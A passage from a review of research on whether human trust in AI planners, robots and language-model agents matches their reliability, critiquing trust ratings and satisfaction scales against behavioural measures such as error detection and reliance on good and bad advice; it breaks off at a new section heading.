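Suppose a user rates their trust in this planner at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. That rating can't be directly compared with the planner's success rate of 50 percent, because the scale doesn't define which rating a 50 percent success rate deserves. One person may give a 5 because they think the planner is usually right, while another may give it because they find the planner useful despite frequent mistakes. Converting the rating to a percentage doesn't solve this. Whether 5 becomes 71 percent (5 divided by 7) or 67 percent (its position between 1 and 7), the result doesn't mean that the user expects that share of plans to work.

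Trust ratings can show whether people trust a better system more. Participants in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* gave higher ratings to a planner that was always right than to one that was right half the time. But the ratings can't show whether the gap was as large as it should have been.

Some measures avoid this problem:

- The share of good plans that people accept and the share of bad plans that they reject. Both have a known ideal, 100 percent.
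- The change in a person's trust after the system makes an error. This compares the person's rating with their own earlier one, so it doesn't matter what a 5 means to them. Trust should fall, and it should fall further if the error reveals a fault that will recur.
- A forecast, such as how many of the next ten plans will work. Researchers can compare this directly with how many do.

Whether people accept a plan is an imperfect measure of their trust in it, because they also consider what is at stake. Someone who thinks a plan is 90 percent likely to work may sensibly reject it if failure would be disastrous.

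### A robot with a faulty camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested explanations with both a reliable and an unreliable robot. Each participant went on three simulated missions to search a town of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to restart the search of the town.

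One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, and about one in six of its recommendations were wrong. Some participants got only the robot's verdict, while others also got its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a list of what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had found.

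The robot used its sensor readings to calculate how likely each danger was, then weighed the risk of injury against the time lost putting on gear. Its explanations were sentence templates filled in with numbers or readings from that calculation. When the camera missed the gunmen but another sensor picked up a sign of danger, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. The explanations therefore tended to look different when the robot was wrong.

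Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people in groups of 18 to 31. The table gives their average rating of the robot's ability, how often they followed its recommendation, and how often they made the right decision.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1–7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
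| Always right | Sensor findings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty | Sensor findings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |

Explanations made no significant difference with the reliable robot. With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust and correct decisions. People also followed the faulty robot more often, but this increase was not significant.

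Going by the ratings alone, explanations seem to have made trust match reliability much less closely. Without explanations, people rated their trust in a robot that never erred 2.08 points higher than their trust in one with a broken camera. The gap was 0.50 when explanations included sensor findings and 0.03 when they included confidence levels.

Their behaviour suggests the opposite. A decision counts as correct when the person follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If F is the share of recommendations followed, C the share of correct decisions and e the robot's error rate, the share of all decisions in which people followed a wrong recommendation is

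w = (F − C + e) / 2

For the faulty robot without explanations, this is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2, or 9.5 percent of all decisions. Since 16.7 percent of the recommendations were wrong, people followed about 57 percent of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives these estimates:

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
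|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor findings | 91% | 34% |

The estimates are rough, partly because people who died searched the town again and so may have met a different mix of buildings. But the pattern is much the same for any error rate between an eighth and a fifth. People followed more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad advice, and these opposite changes were not visible in the overall rate of following it. This is strong evidence that an explanation can calibrate reliance.

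Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot so much because they found it more useful when it helped them judge its advice. Consistent with this, people who saw confidence levels made the right decision 91.9 percent of the time with the faulty robot and 87.8 percent with the perfect one. They trusted the two robots almost equally, which matches how well they did with each robot but not how often each robot was right. The questionnaire was about the robot's ability, but participants may have rated how much it helped them.

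Participants could rely on the robot appropriately without understanding it well. They could do well by putting on gear whenever the confidence level was below about 75 percent, without ever learning that the camera was broken. Yet people who saw the confidence level rated their understanding of the faulty robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who saw only its verdict. Wang and colleagues find this concerning because the confidence level gave no information about how the robot worked. Someone who had to repair the robot would need the sensor findings.

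The study also illustrates the drawback of measuring trust by behaviour. People ignored the perfect robot's advice between 7 and 12 percent of the time, which looks like under-reliance. But putting on gear took only a minute, while dying meant losing all the progress in the town, so a cautious person might put it on even after a "safe" verdict they mostly believed. The researchers evidently counted this choice as wrong, since the share of correct decisions with the perfect robot equals the share of recommendations followed.

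Across all participants, the correlation between rated trust and following the robot was 0.43, so differences in trust account for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. The team averaged each person's ratings over the three missions, which smooths the data but means the results don't show whether trust fell after the robot's mistakes.

### Operators choosing between two plans

The best-known study of trust in recommended plans comes from military research on unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct a team of these vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Participants did eight missions at each of three transparency levels, which differed in how much the display showed about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty.

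The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions at every level because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Similarly, the parent might know that a bridge had closed when the planner didn't. A display of the planner's reasons would show that the route depends on the bridge, so the parent could reject the route. This setting favours transparency because the person already has the missing fact and only needs to see where it matters. A display might help much less if the agent had miscalculated.

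Performance and trust both rose with transparency, while workload and response time didn't. At every level of transparency, an operator who always followed the top recommendation would have been right five times in eight, so better recommendations can't explain the rise in trust. As with the faulty robot, trust may have reflected how useful the display was. The rise in performance is better evidence that transparency helped than the rise in trust.

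Other studies agree more about performance than about trust. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five experiments that varied transparency, including this one. Information about the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information made it worse in some experiments. The trust results conflicted. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas another team found that reasoning raised trust and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports no further rise in trust from adding uncertainty.

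A disagreement like this is hard to interpret because a single rating mixes trust in the plan with trust in the system. Telling people that a plan may fail could lower their trust in the plan but raise their trust in the system that reports the risk.

Later experiments therefore test whether people accept the right advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose the best vehicle for each mission. They could take the recommended Plan A, which was right 75 percent of the time, or switch to Plan B. Showing how the system had reached its recommendation made their choices more accurate, but showing its confidence did not. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* puts the effect of transparency in the same research group's earlier experiments at d = 0.43, which is small to medium. The lowest level of transparency consistently did badly, so *Transparent Automated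 Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left it out.

The result for confidence seems to contradict the robot study, where a confidence level helped about as much as the sensor findings. This may be because the robot's confidence dropped when its sensors disagreed, which was often when it was wrong. A confidence figure can help people reject bad advice only if it is lower for bad advice than for good. It may also add little when people can inspect the considerations behind a recommendation.

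### Plausible plans for everyday errands

Language-model agents present their plans in fluent text, which can make a bad plan look good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people deal with such plans. An agent based on GPT-3.5, an older language model, planned six errands for 248 participants and then carried them out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the six plans were flawed.

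The study varied how involved people were. Some could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone saw the plan in the same form, a list of steps, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have helped. It does show how well people judge a written plan by reading or editing it.

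For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted one with a lower grade. Average calibration was about 0.50 in every group. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored the same, because half of the agent's plans were flawed.

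In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, the published figures imply that people trusted 87 percent of the good plans and 87 percent of the flawed ones, so on average they couldn't tell them apart. The table shows the results for people who could change neither the plan nor its execution.

| Task | Plan's grade (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
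| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The last column shows a weakness in the calibration measure, which compares trust with the plan's grade rather than with the outcome. People who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated although it worked 78 percent of the time, while those who trusted the Japan plan counted as calibrated although it almost always failed, usually because the agent picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants still look poorly calibrated when trust is compared with success, because the success rate ranged from 0 to 98 percent while trust stayed between 79 and 94.

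The currency task shows why bad plans were hard to spot. The user wanted to make two exchanges, and the plan put both in the same step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but the plan looked complete to anyone who had forgotten the rule. He et al. conclude that plausible but wrong plans misled people into trusting the agent.

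Editing helped repair this plan, raising its average grade from 2.0 to about 2.35 and the agent's success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also damaged plans that were already good. The alarm plan's grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could only edit, and the success rate was 75 percent, compared with 95 percent for people who couldn't intervene. Correcting individual actions was more useful in the Japan task, where it raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent.

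Neither kind of involvement improved calibration. Both increased parts of the workload and made people less confident in the stage they had worked on, but this lower confidence didn't help them judge which plans to trust. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly (a correlation of −0.20).

### Agents that show their steps

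More recent studies look at what agents show users while they work. Kirmayr and colleagues tested a voice assistant in a stationary car mock-up with 45 people. In a typical task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, navigate there, and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. In one condition, it announced its planned steps and results as it went, for example that it had found the contact. In the other, it stayed silent until it gave a full answer. All participants tried both, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

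People rated their trust higher with the updates, with an effect size of 0.38 (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of people gave higher trust ratings with updates. The updates had a much larger effect on how fast the assistant seemed (1.01), and people also found the task slightly less demanding.

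Both versions eventually gave people the result, so the study mainly compares information during the wait with information after it. Trust may have risen as much because the updates broke an uncomfortable silence as because people saw the steps. The study measured trust only as a rating, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. It didn't test whether drivers would notice if the assistant had found the wrong contact, although updates might well help them catch such a mistake early.

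In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable, but they wanted the detail again for unfamiliar or important requests. Users of other agents already behave somewhat like this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8 percent of survey respondents reported paying less attention to an agent's actions after it had worked reliably several times. This is reasonable if past success predicts future success, but it also means many people will have stopped reading the displayed steps by the time a rare error appears in them.

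Interviews in *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use agents, also link visibility with reliance. Every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their research question, and less when they couldn't. By their own account, they responded to what the decisions were and not just to seeing them, but this doesn't show whether they judged the decisions correctly.

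Seeing more of an agent's work doesn't guarantee that people find its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often missed the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their detection rate varied substantially between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so they couldn't use their confidence to judge which tasks needed closer checking.

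### Agents that show the choices they made

An agent can follow every instruction and still produce something its user doesn't want, because instructions leave choices open. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent finds a real price, but it is for state residents, and some of the pupils aren't residents. Checking the agent's steps against the aquarium's website wouldn't reveal the problem. The teacher needs to know that the agent made an assumption and that a different one would change the price.

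The team tested this idea with data analysis, where different defensible methods can give different answers to the same question. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. For each of two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, they gave an estimate, saw results presented as an AI's work, and then gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the team chose because its result was the highest or lowest of nine. For the other they saw three or all nine analyses, with the choices behind each.

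The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the result they saw:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)

The weight a person gives a result ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), so someone who first estimates 10, sees a result of 20 and then estimates 17 has given it a weight of 0.7. People gave extreme results a weight about 0.28 lower when they saw alternatives, a large effect (−0.63). Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

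Showing alternatives did reduce over-reliance, but the conditions made this easy to achieve. The single result was always an extreme one, so people who adopted it were bound to look misled. Had it come from the middle of the range, relying on it would have done less damage and the alternatives would have had less to correct. These questions also have no known right answer. The study shows that alternatives stop people from relying too heavily on an unusual result, which is valuable, but it does not show that they help people identify the best analysis.

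People spent about 138 seconds longer when they saw several analyses, and they found both the task and the display more demanding. The study was too small to establish whether nine analyses worked better than three. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that showing a small sample of analyses may be a good compromise. Leaving people to think of other options themselves looks unpromising, since only six participants proposed a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next.

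Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tried to reveal such choices while the agent was still working. Their study, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, describes Sidecar, a panel they built beside the main chat that lists decisions the user never asked for. When an agent is building a tool for organising a shared dinner, for instance, the panel might show the formula the agent has chosen for the number of dishes. The panel also suggests ideas and lets the user ask questions without interrupting the agent.

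Sixteen employees of a technology company used an agent with and without the panel, either to make short videos or to build small web tools. Six said they noticed unwanted decisions during the run, while they could still intervene. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different kind and stepped in. Without the panel, this participant had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

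The panel made the work more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 5.0 out of 7 compared with 2.5 without it. People also spent less of their waiting time in other browser tabs (13 percent instead of 35). This helps people who want to stay focused, but it is a drawback for those who hand work to an agent so they can do something else.

The study didn't measure how many unwanted decisions people missed, so it can't show how well they oversaw the agent. It also can't separate the effect of the list of decisions from that of the panel's other features. The panel may also just shift what people rely on. Many participants paid more attention to it than to the code in the main chat, so a decision that the panel left out could be even easier to miss.

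### Do explanations calibrate trust or mainly persuade?

Supporters argue that explanations calibrate trust by exposing a system's limits. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes displays for soldiers working with robots, reports that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. Sceptics answer that explanations mainly persuade, because people take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence.

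Higher trust ratings don't show whether trust matches reliability, because ratings are likely to rise whenever an explanation makes a system more useful or more impressive. Trust grew in Chakraborti and colleagues' rescue study and did not change significantly in the StarCraft study, but neither result shows whether people trusted the system as much as its reliability warranted.

The robot study is more informative because the same robot gave both right and wrong advice. With explanations, people followed more of the right advice and apparently much less of the wrong advice. If the explanations had only made the robot more persuasive, people should have followed more of both. Explanations also didn't significantly raise trust in the perfect robot, but its ratings already had little room to rise.

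The errands study is the best evidence for the sceptics, though it didn't test explanations as such. People had only the agent's numbered steps to tell them what it would do, and they found the flawed plans as convincing as the good ones. Wang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues that also supports the sceptics. Participants were told beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. This raised their trust and gave them a reason to excuse mistakes, but it didn't help them recognise a particular one.

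These cases differ in whether the explanation changes when the advice is wrong. The robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, and its list of findings could show a suspicious conversation next to an all-clear from the camera. The flawed errand plans contained no such sign. An explanation that reads the same for good and bad plans can change how many plans people accept, but it can't help them tell the good plans from the bad ones.

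Language models are a difficult case because their explanations can repeat the mistakes in their plans and sound just as sure. Information from outside the agent's account, such as a separate check of what the plan achieves or the results of choices the agent didn't make, is more likely to reveal a mistake. But it only helps if people read it, and they are least likely to when the agent has rarely failed before.

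## Satisfaction ratings in place of understanding

People are more likely to read an explanation they like, but liking it doesn't mean they have learned anything from it. Many studies still rely on questionnaires about the explanations. A questionnaire takes little work and suits almost any system, whereas a test of understanding needs new questions, with right answers, for each task. The table compares the two, using invented questions about the family planner.

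| What researchers measure | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied are you with the explanation of why the plan leaves out cooking? |
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you prefer? |
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand which activities fit together? |
| Tested understanding | Can the parent attend the match and also cook dinner? |

Only the last question has a right answer. A parent can be satisfied, prefer the longer explanation, feel well informed and still answer that question wrong. Conversely, causal explanations in Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft study improved people's predictions without significantly raising their ratings of their own understanding.

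### A scale for the feeling of understanding

Researchers often borrow their questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, published in 2018 by Hoffman and colleagues, who define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale is therefore designed to measure a feeling. After working with a system, users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. The first is that they understand how the system works. The other seven are that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and that it shows how to use the system, shows how accurate the system is and lets them judge when to trust it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used all eight with slightly different wording.

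The last two statements measure only whether people believe they can judge the system, not whether their trust is calibrated. Participants in He and colleagues' study of everyday errands trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, yet some of them might sincerely have agreed that the agent's list of steps let them judge when to trust it.

To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in DARPA's explainable AI programme to mark each of nine drafts as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Their answers indicate that specialists found the statements relevant, but don't show whether satisfied users understand more. The team dropped one statement, that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, so someone who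 agrees with everything out of politeness or haste now gives the highest possible score.

In the team's small test of good and deliberately bad explanations, described earlier, the good ones averaged 42.75. The maximum on the published scale is 40, from eight answers of 5, so the raters must have used a different version. One of the bad explanations claimed that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the route earlier hurricanes most often took from the same place. This is wrong, but it is clear and sounds complete, so a reader who knows nothing about forecasting has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. The paper gives no separate ratings for it.

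Hoffman and colleagues did not intend the scale to replace tests of understanding. They describe separate ways to examine a user's mental model, such as asking people to predict what the system will do and justify the prediction, or to find the mistakes in an explanation. They recommend using more than one, because people can do well on one task and badly on another. They also warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The updated version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), still treats satisfaction, mental models, trust and performance as separate things to measure.

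### Empty explanations that please as much as useful ones

Shymanski tested whether satisfaction ratings can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. In the study, 189 participants in the United States chose the age at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. One group also received useful explanations, another received placebic (empty) ones, and a third received none. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations.

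For a person expected to live a long time, the useful explanation was that filing later brings larger monthly payments, which is worthwhile for someone who will collect them for many years. The placebic explanation only repeated that filing at 70 would pay the most in the long run.

In the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. Useful explanations were clearly better than placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus people earned (p = 0.036) but not for their errors (p = 0.073). Yet the two groups that saw explanations were almost equally satisfied with the program. An equivalence test indicated that their ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

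This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can miss a difference in learning, but the choice of statements to rate matters. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the program or working with it, which has little to do with what it explained. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases and prepare for new ones. People rated useful explanations somewhat higher on these, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.091). A larger study might have found that people can partly tell when an explanation has taught them something.

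Participants who made smaller errors also rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32). This could mean that ratings track learning, but participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire, so they may have been rating their results instead.

The same design would suit plan explanations, although choosing a pension age doesn't involve planning a sequence of actions. Participants no longer have the explanation when they are tested, and the test uses new cases, so they can't do well just by reading the answer.

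### Robot routes rated by a crowd

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* bases its conclusions about understanding and trust entirely on ratings. Its robot crosses a grid map, and the system first works out where the choice of direction matters, much as Amir and Amir's method does for Ms. Pac-Man. In one example, moving east leaves about 5.7 squares to travel on average, compared with about 9.7 for moving south. The system can justify the move east as leading to the shortest route or as keeping the most options open. It can also shorten its account of a route by leaving out squares where the choice makes no difference.

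The study had 100 crowd workers and three maps, each with a marked route. For every map, participants rated and compared the seven explanations mentioned earlier, which ranged from no explanation to one that combined all these features. The paper concludes that contrastive explanations can improve understanding and trust while reducing the mental effort of following a route.

The results are mixed. People gave higher ratings for understanding when a single move came with a reason, but the paper states that the version combining all the features did not increase understanding, although the team had predicted it would. 28.7 percent chose this version as their favourite, barely more than the 27 percent who chose the one that mentioned only flexibility.

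People also preferred a full list of the robot's moves to a list of the important ones, by 57.7 to 26.3 percent, and rated their understanding higher with the full list. The full list only described the route participants could already see on the map, so they may have favored it because it was longer. The claim about mental effort is based on the time people spent answering questions about each explanation, but a shorter text takes less time to read even if people learn nothing from it.

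The comparison with no explanation isn't informative either, because participants had to rate how well they understood an explanation that didn't exist, so a low rating was almost inevitable. The p-values are also too small, because the statistical tests treat the 2,100 ratings as independent even though each person gave 21 of them. The researchers could easily have tested understanding directly by showing people a new map without a route and asking which way the robot would turn.

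### Game strategies rated by eight experts

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) used far fewer participants but chose eight strategy-game players who each had more than seven years of experience. The players examined an agent that plays a simplified war game. The explanation system learns from recorded games how the numbers of different units affect one another and draws the effects as arrows. For example, a chain of arrows from the agent's barracks to its long-range units and then to the enemy's heavy units suggests that building barracks will help the agent reduce the enemy's heavy units.

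The experts saw one diagram for the whole game and others for particular situations. The diagrams for particular situations also showed how strong each effect was. The table gives the experts' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement | Whole game | Particular situation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
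| The explanations included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

Average trust ratings for the situation diagrams ranged from 4.00 to 4.75. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts found the system useful for interpreting the agent's strategies and that it could increase trust. They call this evidence exploratory, which is fair. Nobody rated another kind of explanation on the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 4.5 is a good score. One expert didn't understand a pair of arrows until the experimenter clarified them, so the experimenter's help may partly explain the ratings.

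Besides giving ratings, participants predicted what would happen next in the game. All eight answers were right with the situation diagrams, compared with four of eight without them. Without the diagrams, people could look back at earlier moments and see numerical scores for how much each feature mattered. If each expert answered once with the diagrams and once without, as the totals suggest, the whole difference comes from four people, and a result at least this one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight.

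One of the published questions was also about an effect that the arrows show, namely which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A correct answer may therefore show only that someone could read the diagram. This small test is still better evidence of understanding than the ratings are, because some people got it wrong.

### The format people choose and the errors they find

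Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's preferences with their ability to find mistakes. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them solutions written by GPT-5. Each person worked on three problems of one type (arithmetic, factual or logical) and saw each one solved in six formats.

For one problem, participants looked for errors. The researchers had inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions and left the others correct. For another, they rated how easy the reasoning was to understand and how much they would rely on it. At the end, participants chose the format they found most helpful overall for evaluating an AI's output.

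| Format | Votes | False alarms | Wrong step found | Ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then the solution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.12 |
| Smaller questions answered in order | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.28 |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.08 |
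| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.66 |
| Several attempts with a majority answer | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.61 |

The other five participants saw no difference. A false alarm means someone didn't accept a correct solution as error-free. The fourth column covers only people who picked a specific step in a flawed solution.

The plan-first format won the vote with 26 percent, but people were much better at finding the wrong step in plain text. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats although simpler ones help them more. Plan-first beat plain text by only two votes, which could easily be chance, but the three structured formats together received 31 of the 50 votes.

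The gap in false alarms is also small, at three answers (p is about 0.42 if the answers are independent). The gap in identifying which step was wrong is much larger (p is about 0.004). People noticed an error about equally often in both formats, so the plain text mainly helped them locate it.

However, the researchers made only six flawed solutions in each of these two formats, so one or two mistakes that were unusually hard to find could account for much of this difference. None of the 12 people who found the wrong step in a plan-first solution classified the mistake as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text, so the plan-first mistakes may have been less clear.

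Some of the ratings did agree with the test. Plain text scored highest for ease and for willingness to rely on it. When participants voted on which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose the smaller questions and 10 chose plain text, the two formats in which people did best. Only 5 chose plan-first. But plan-first got 16 votes as the format that made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, compared with 4 for plain text. People seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them find mistakes, but based their overall choice partly on other qualities.

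A plan for solving an arithmetic problem also differs from a plan for driving a family around town, because it is followed by a solution that people can check line by line. For the family's trip, people have to check the plan itself, and its mistakes may involve facts it never mentions, such as a closed bridge. The study therefore doesn't show that people would judge plans like the family's better from plain text.

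### Ratings that agree mainly with other ratings

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with none, using 286 crowd workers. Participants read a short description of an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice common-sense question, such as what that person would probably prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer. On 5 of the 14 main questions, the suggestion was wrong and the agent's explanation supported it. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tested explanation formats rather than systems that generate explanations.

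Afterwards, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on 30 statements, for a total between 30 and 210. The highest score, 177, went to explanations of how the story would have to change for another answer to be right. A table of probabilities for each answer scored 145, significantly below every other kind of explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice.

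Participants who received no explanations gave an average total of 158, or more than 5 out of 7 per statement. The statements included "The explanations were useful." They may have been thinking of the agent's suggestions, or just agreeing politely. Either way, their score can't measure what an explanation taught them.

Across all participants, ratings of the explanations had a correlation of 0.56 with trust and 0.15 with the number of correct answers. The second correlation is statistically significant, but the ratings account for only about 2 percent of the variation in performance. The stronger correlation with trust may come partly from people's general mood or tendency to agree, which would raise both ratings. It shows only that people who rated the explanations highly also tended to rate the agent highly, though Silva and colleagues see it as confirming that explainable agents are more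 trustworthy.

The equal scores also don't prove that explanations can't help. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and many participants could probably answer common-sense questions without help. The explanations also supported wrong answers as much as right ones. The poor rating for probabilities is a particularly weak reason to avoid them, since a confidence figure helped people reject bad advice in Wang and colleagues' robot study.

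### The argument for measuring behaviour

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people do with them. They start from the idea that people need explanations for different purposes. A developer may want to find a fault in an agent, while a teammate may want to coordinate with it. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other, so researchers have to specify the audience and the goal before they can call an explanation good.

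An explanation therefore succeeds if it helps its audience achieve that goal. Finding faults and coordinating are both behaviours, so success should be observable. Gyevnar and Towers call this property actionability and define it as the ability to affect or change human behaviour. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it also covers a persuasive explanation that leads a parent to accept more failing plans. Most of the tests they propose avoid this problem by having right answers or measuring how well a team performs.

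Ratings measure opinions, which may not match what people can do, and the pension study supports this point. Good ratings alone therefore can't show that an explanation works if its purpose is to improve an ability. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it, and that researchers often adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without knowing enough about survey design.

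Gyevnar and Towers use a small game world, in which a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons, to show what researchers could measure instead. Besides predicting the soldier's next move, participants could say whether it prioritizes protecting the farmer or killing skeletons. They could also name its next subgoal, such as crossing a bridge, or say what change in the scene would make it act differently. When a person and an agent work together, researchers could measure how much they achieve or how often they get in each other's way.

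These measures have weaknesses too, many of which Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge. People may guess the next move, a team may finish its task without using the explanation, and response times vary for many reasons. The argument is also weaker when an explanation has no practical goal. A parent may want to know why the planner dropped the match even if nothing can be done about it, and satisfying the parent is then part of the explanation's purpose.

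### What ratings are good for

Ratings can also capture how much effort an explanation takes to use, which a test score does not measure. Two explanations may lead to equally good plans while one is much more tiring to use. Asking people how hard they had to work is imperfect, but it is more direct than timing them, since someone may finish quickly because the task was easy or because they gave up.

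People must also be willing to use an explanation before it can help them. In Eifler and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of first-time users never asked the planner a question, even though they were being paid to find good plans. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting opinions alongside test results, partly to learn whether people are likely to adopt a tool. Fouilhé and colleagues' chat users rated their explanations as more helpful but made no better plans. This is a reason to offer the chat, but not to claim that it improved understanding. Opinions given after an hour are still only a rough guide to whether people will keep using a tool.

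Opinions also help designers improve an explanation. The expert in the war-game study who struggled with the arrows had found something the designers could fix. *Position* (2020) argues that satisfaction questionnaires are a reasonable way to assess one or a few explanations, but that judging large numbers requires better ways to assess the explanations themselves. Ratings from people who know the task may also be more useful than those from newcomers, according to earlier research that Shymanski cites. This would support Zhang and colleagues' choice of experts, though not their sample size.

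But a high satisfaction rating can be a warning sign. Hoffman and colleagues point out that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a faulty mental model. Someone satisfied with a wrong explanation has no reason to ask another question.

The timing of a questionnaire also matters. Shymanski describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested on their mental model. Trying to use their knowledge apparently showed them how little they had. Researchers who want realistic ratings could therefore ask for them after a test but before giving people their scores.

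## Small samples, proxy tasks and weak comparisons

A test with right answers is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, but it can still be misleading. Too few people may take it, or it may have little to do with the decision the explanation is meant to support. The comparison group may also differ in ways other than the explanation.

### How many people an experiment needs

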